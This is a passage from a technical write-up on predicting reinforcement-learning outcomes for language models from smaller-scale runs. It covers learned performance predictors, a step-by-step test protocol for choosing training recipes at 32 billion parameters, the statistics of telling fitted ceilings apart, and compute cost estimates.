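RL can take a model beyond its initial coverage, however, because practice on some problems can raise the success rate on others. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly amplified moves that the policy already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, along with some wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics problems that their model had failed 128 times out of 128. Larger groups of responses still increased the share of these problems that the model solved at least once, although the average score fell. The model may already have been able to solve some of them, since a model with a 2% success rate on a problem has about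 an 8% chance of failing it 128 times in a row.

### Predictors learned from past runs

The main example of this approach is a neural network that Hu and colleagues trained on past runs published by Magnusson and colleagues. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic fits.

The network's strongest results came from unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues trained it only on models with up to 1 billion parameters, then tested it on models with up to 12 billion and on a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a standard transformer. The logistic fits had about four times as much error on these models as on new seeds of familiar ones, while the network's error stayed well below theirs. The network also predicted performance on 13 tasks it hadn't been trained on more accurately than logistic fits made to those same tasks.

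The network gives a range as well as a single forecast. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of actual results, so a developer could use them to judge how uncertain each forecast is. The network kept about 90% of its advantage over the logistic fits when its input was only past task scores, without token probabilities. That is encouraging for RL, where developers already record scores throughout a run.

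Every test used pretraining checkpoints. RL runs can collapse, change their response length or switch between answer formats, and a network trained only on these checkpoints has no examples of this. The published baselines also omit a forecast of no change in accuracy, which could do well on tasks where small models remain near chance. A library of 144 RL runs at 16,000 GPU-hours each would take 2.3 million GPU-hours, about six times the compute of the whole ScaleRL study. Shorter runs would use less compute, but many would end before their curves had bent.

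### A test protocol

Suppose the developer wants to choose among several recipes or data mixtures for a 32-billion-parameter tutor, using models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters from the same family. The following test would show whether the small models are a reliable guide:

1. Retune at each size. Every option gets the same number of trial settings, chosen on problems that play no part in the final score. At 32 billion parameters such a search is too expensive, so the developer extrapolates the best settings from the smaller models. If the extrapolated settings are poor, that counts as a failure of the method, because a real project would face the same problem.
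2. Repeat seeds. At least three runs of each option at each size, with different data orders as well as different random numbers, give an estimate of the noise. A collapsed run stays in the results.
3. Register the forecast. Before the large runs begin, the developer publishes the formula and its constants, the predicted score of each option with a range, the predicted ranking and the test problems. The Marin team did this for its pretraining forecast.
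4. Hold out the largest size. All the options run at 32 billion parameters, including the predicted losers. As Magnusson and colleagues point out, developers usually train only the option they chose, and so never learn whether another would have done better.
5. Compare with simple baselines. One baseline assumes that the ranking at 8 billion parameters will hold. Another assumes that each option's score will rise as much from 8 to 32 billion as it did from 2 to 8 billion. A third takes the developer's usual recipe without any experiments. A scaling law that does no better than these isn't worth its extra runs.

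The repeats determine which differences the test can detect. Suppose each of two fitted ceilings is uncertain by 0.02, the margin from the ScaleRL study. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028

so the ceilings need to differ by about 0.03 before the developer can tell them apart. The gain from larger batches in that study, 0.035, passes this stricter test as well. The calculation treats 0.02 as the half-width of a 95% range. If it were a standard error, the necessary difference would be nearly 0.06. Averaging four runs of each recipe would halve either figure.

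The developer should score the forecasts in three ways: the error in points, the share of pairs in the right order, and the performance lost by choosing the predicted winner instead of the actual one. One correctly ordered pair is weak evidence, since a coin toss would get it right half the time. With ten independent pairs, guessing gets eight or more right about 5% of the time. Seven options give 21 pairs, but these aren't independent, because misplacing one option can put several pairs in the wrong order.

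Starting with preference optimization would take the least compute. A 7-billion-parameter DPO run took Li six GPU-hours, so testing seven options with three seeds each at that size would take 126 GPU-hours, before any tuning. Running RL 21 times at 16,000 GPU-hours per run would take 336,000 GPU-hours, close to the compute used in the entire ScaleRL study.
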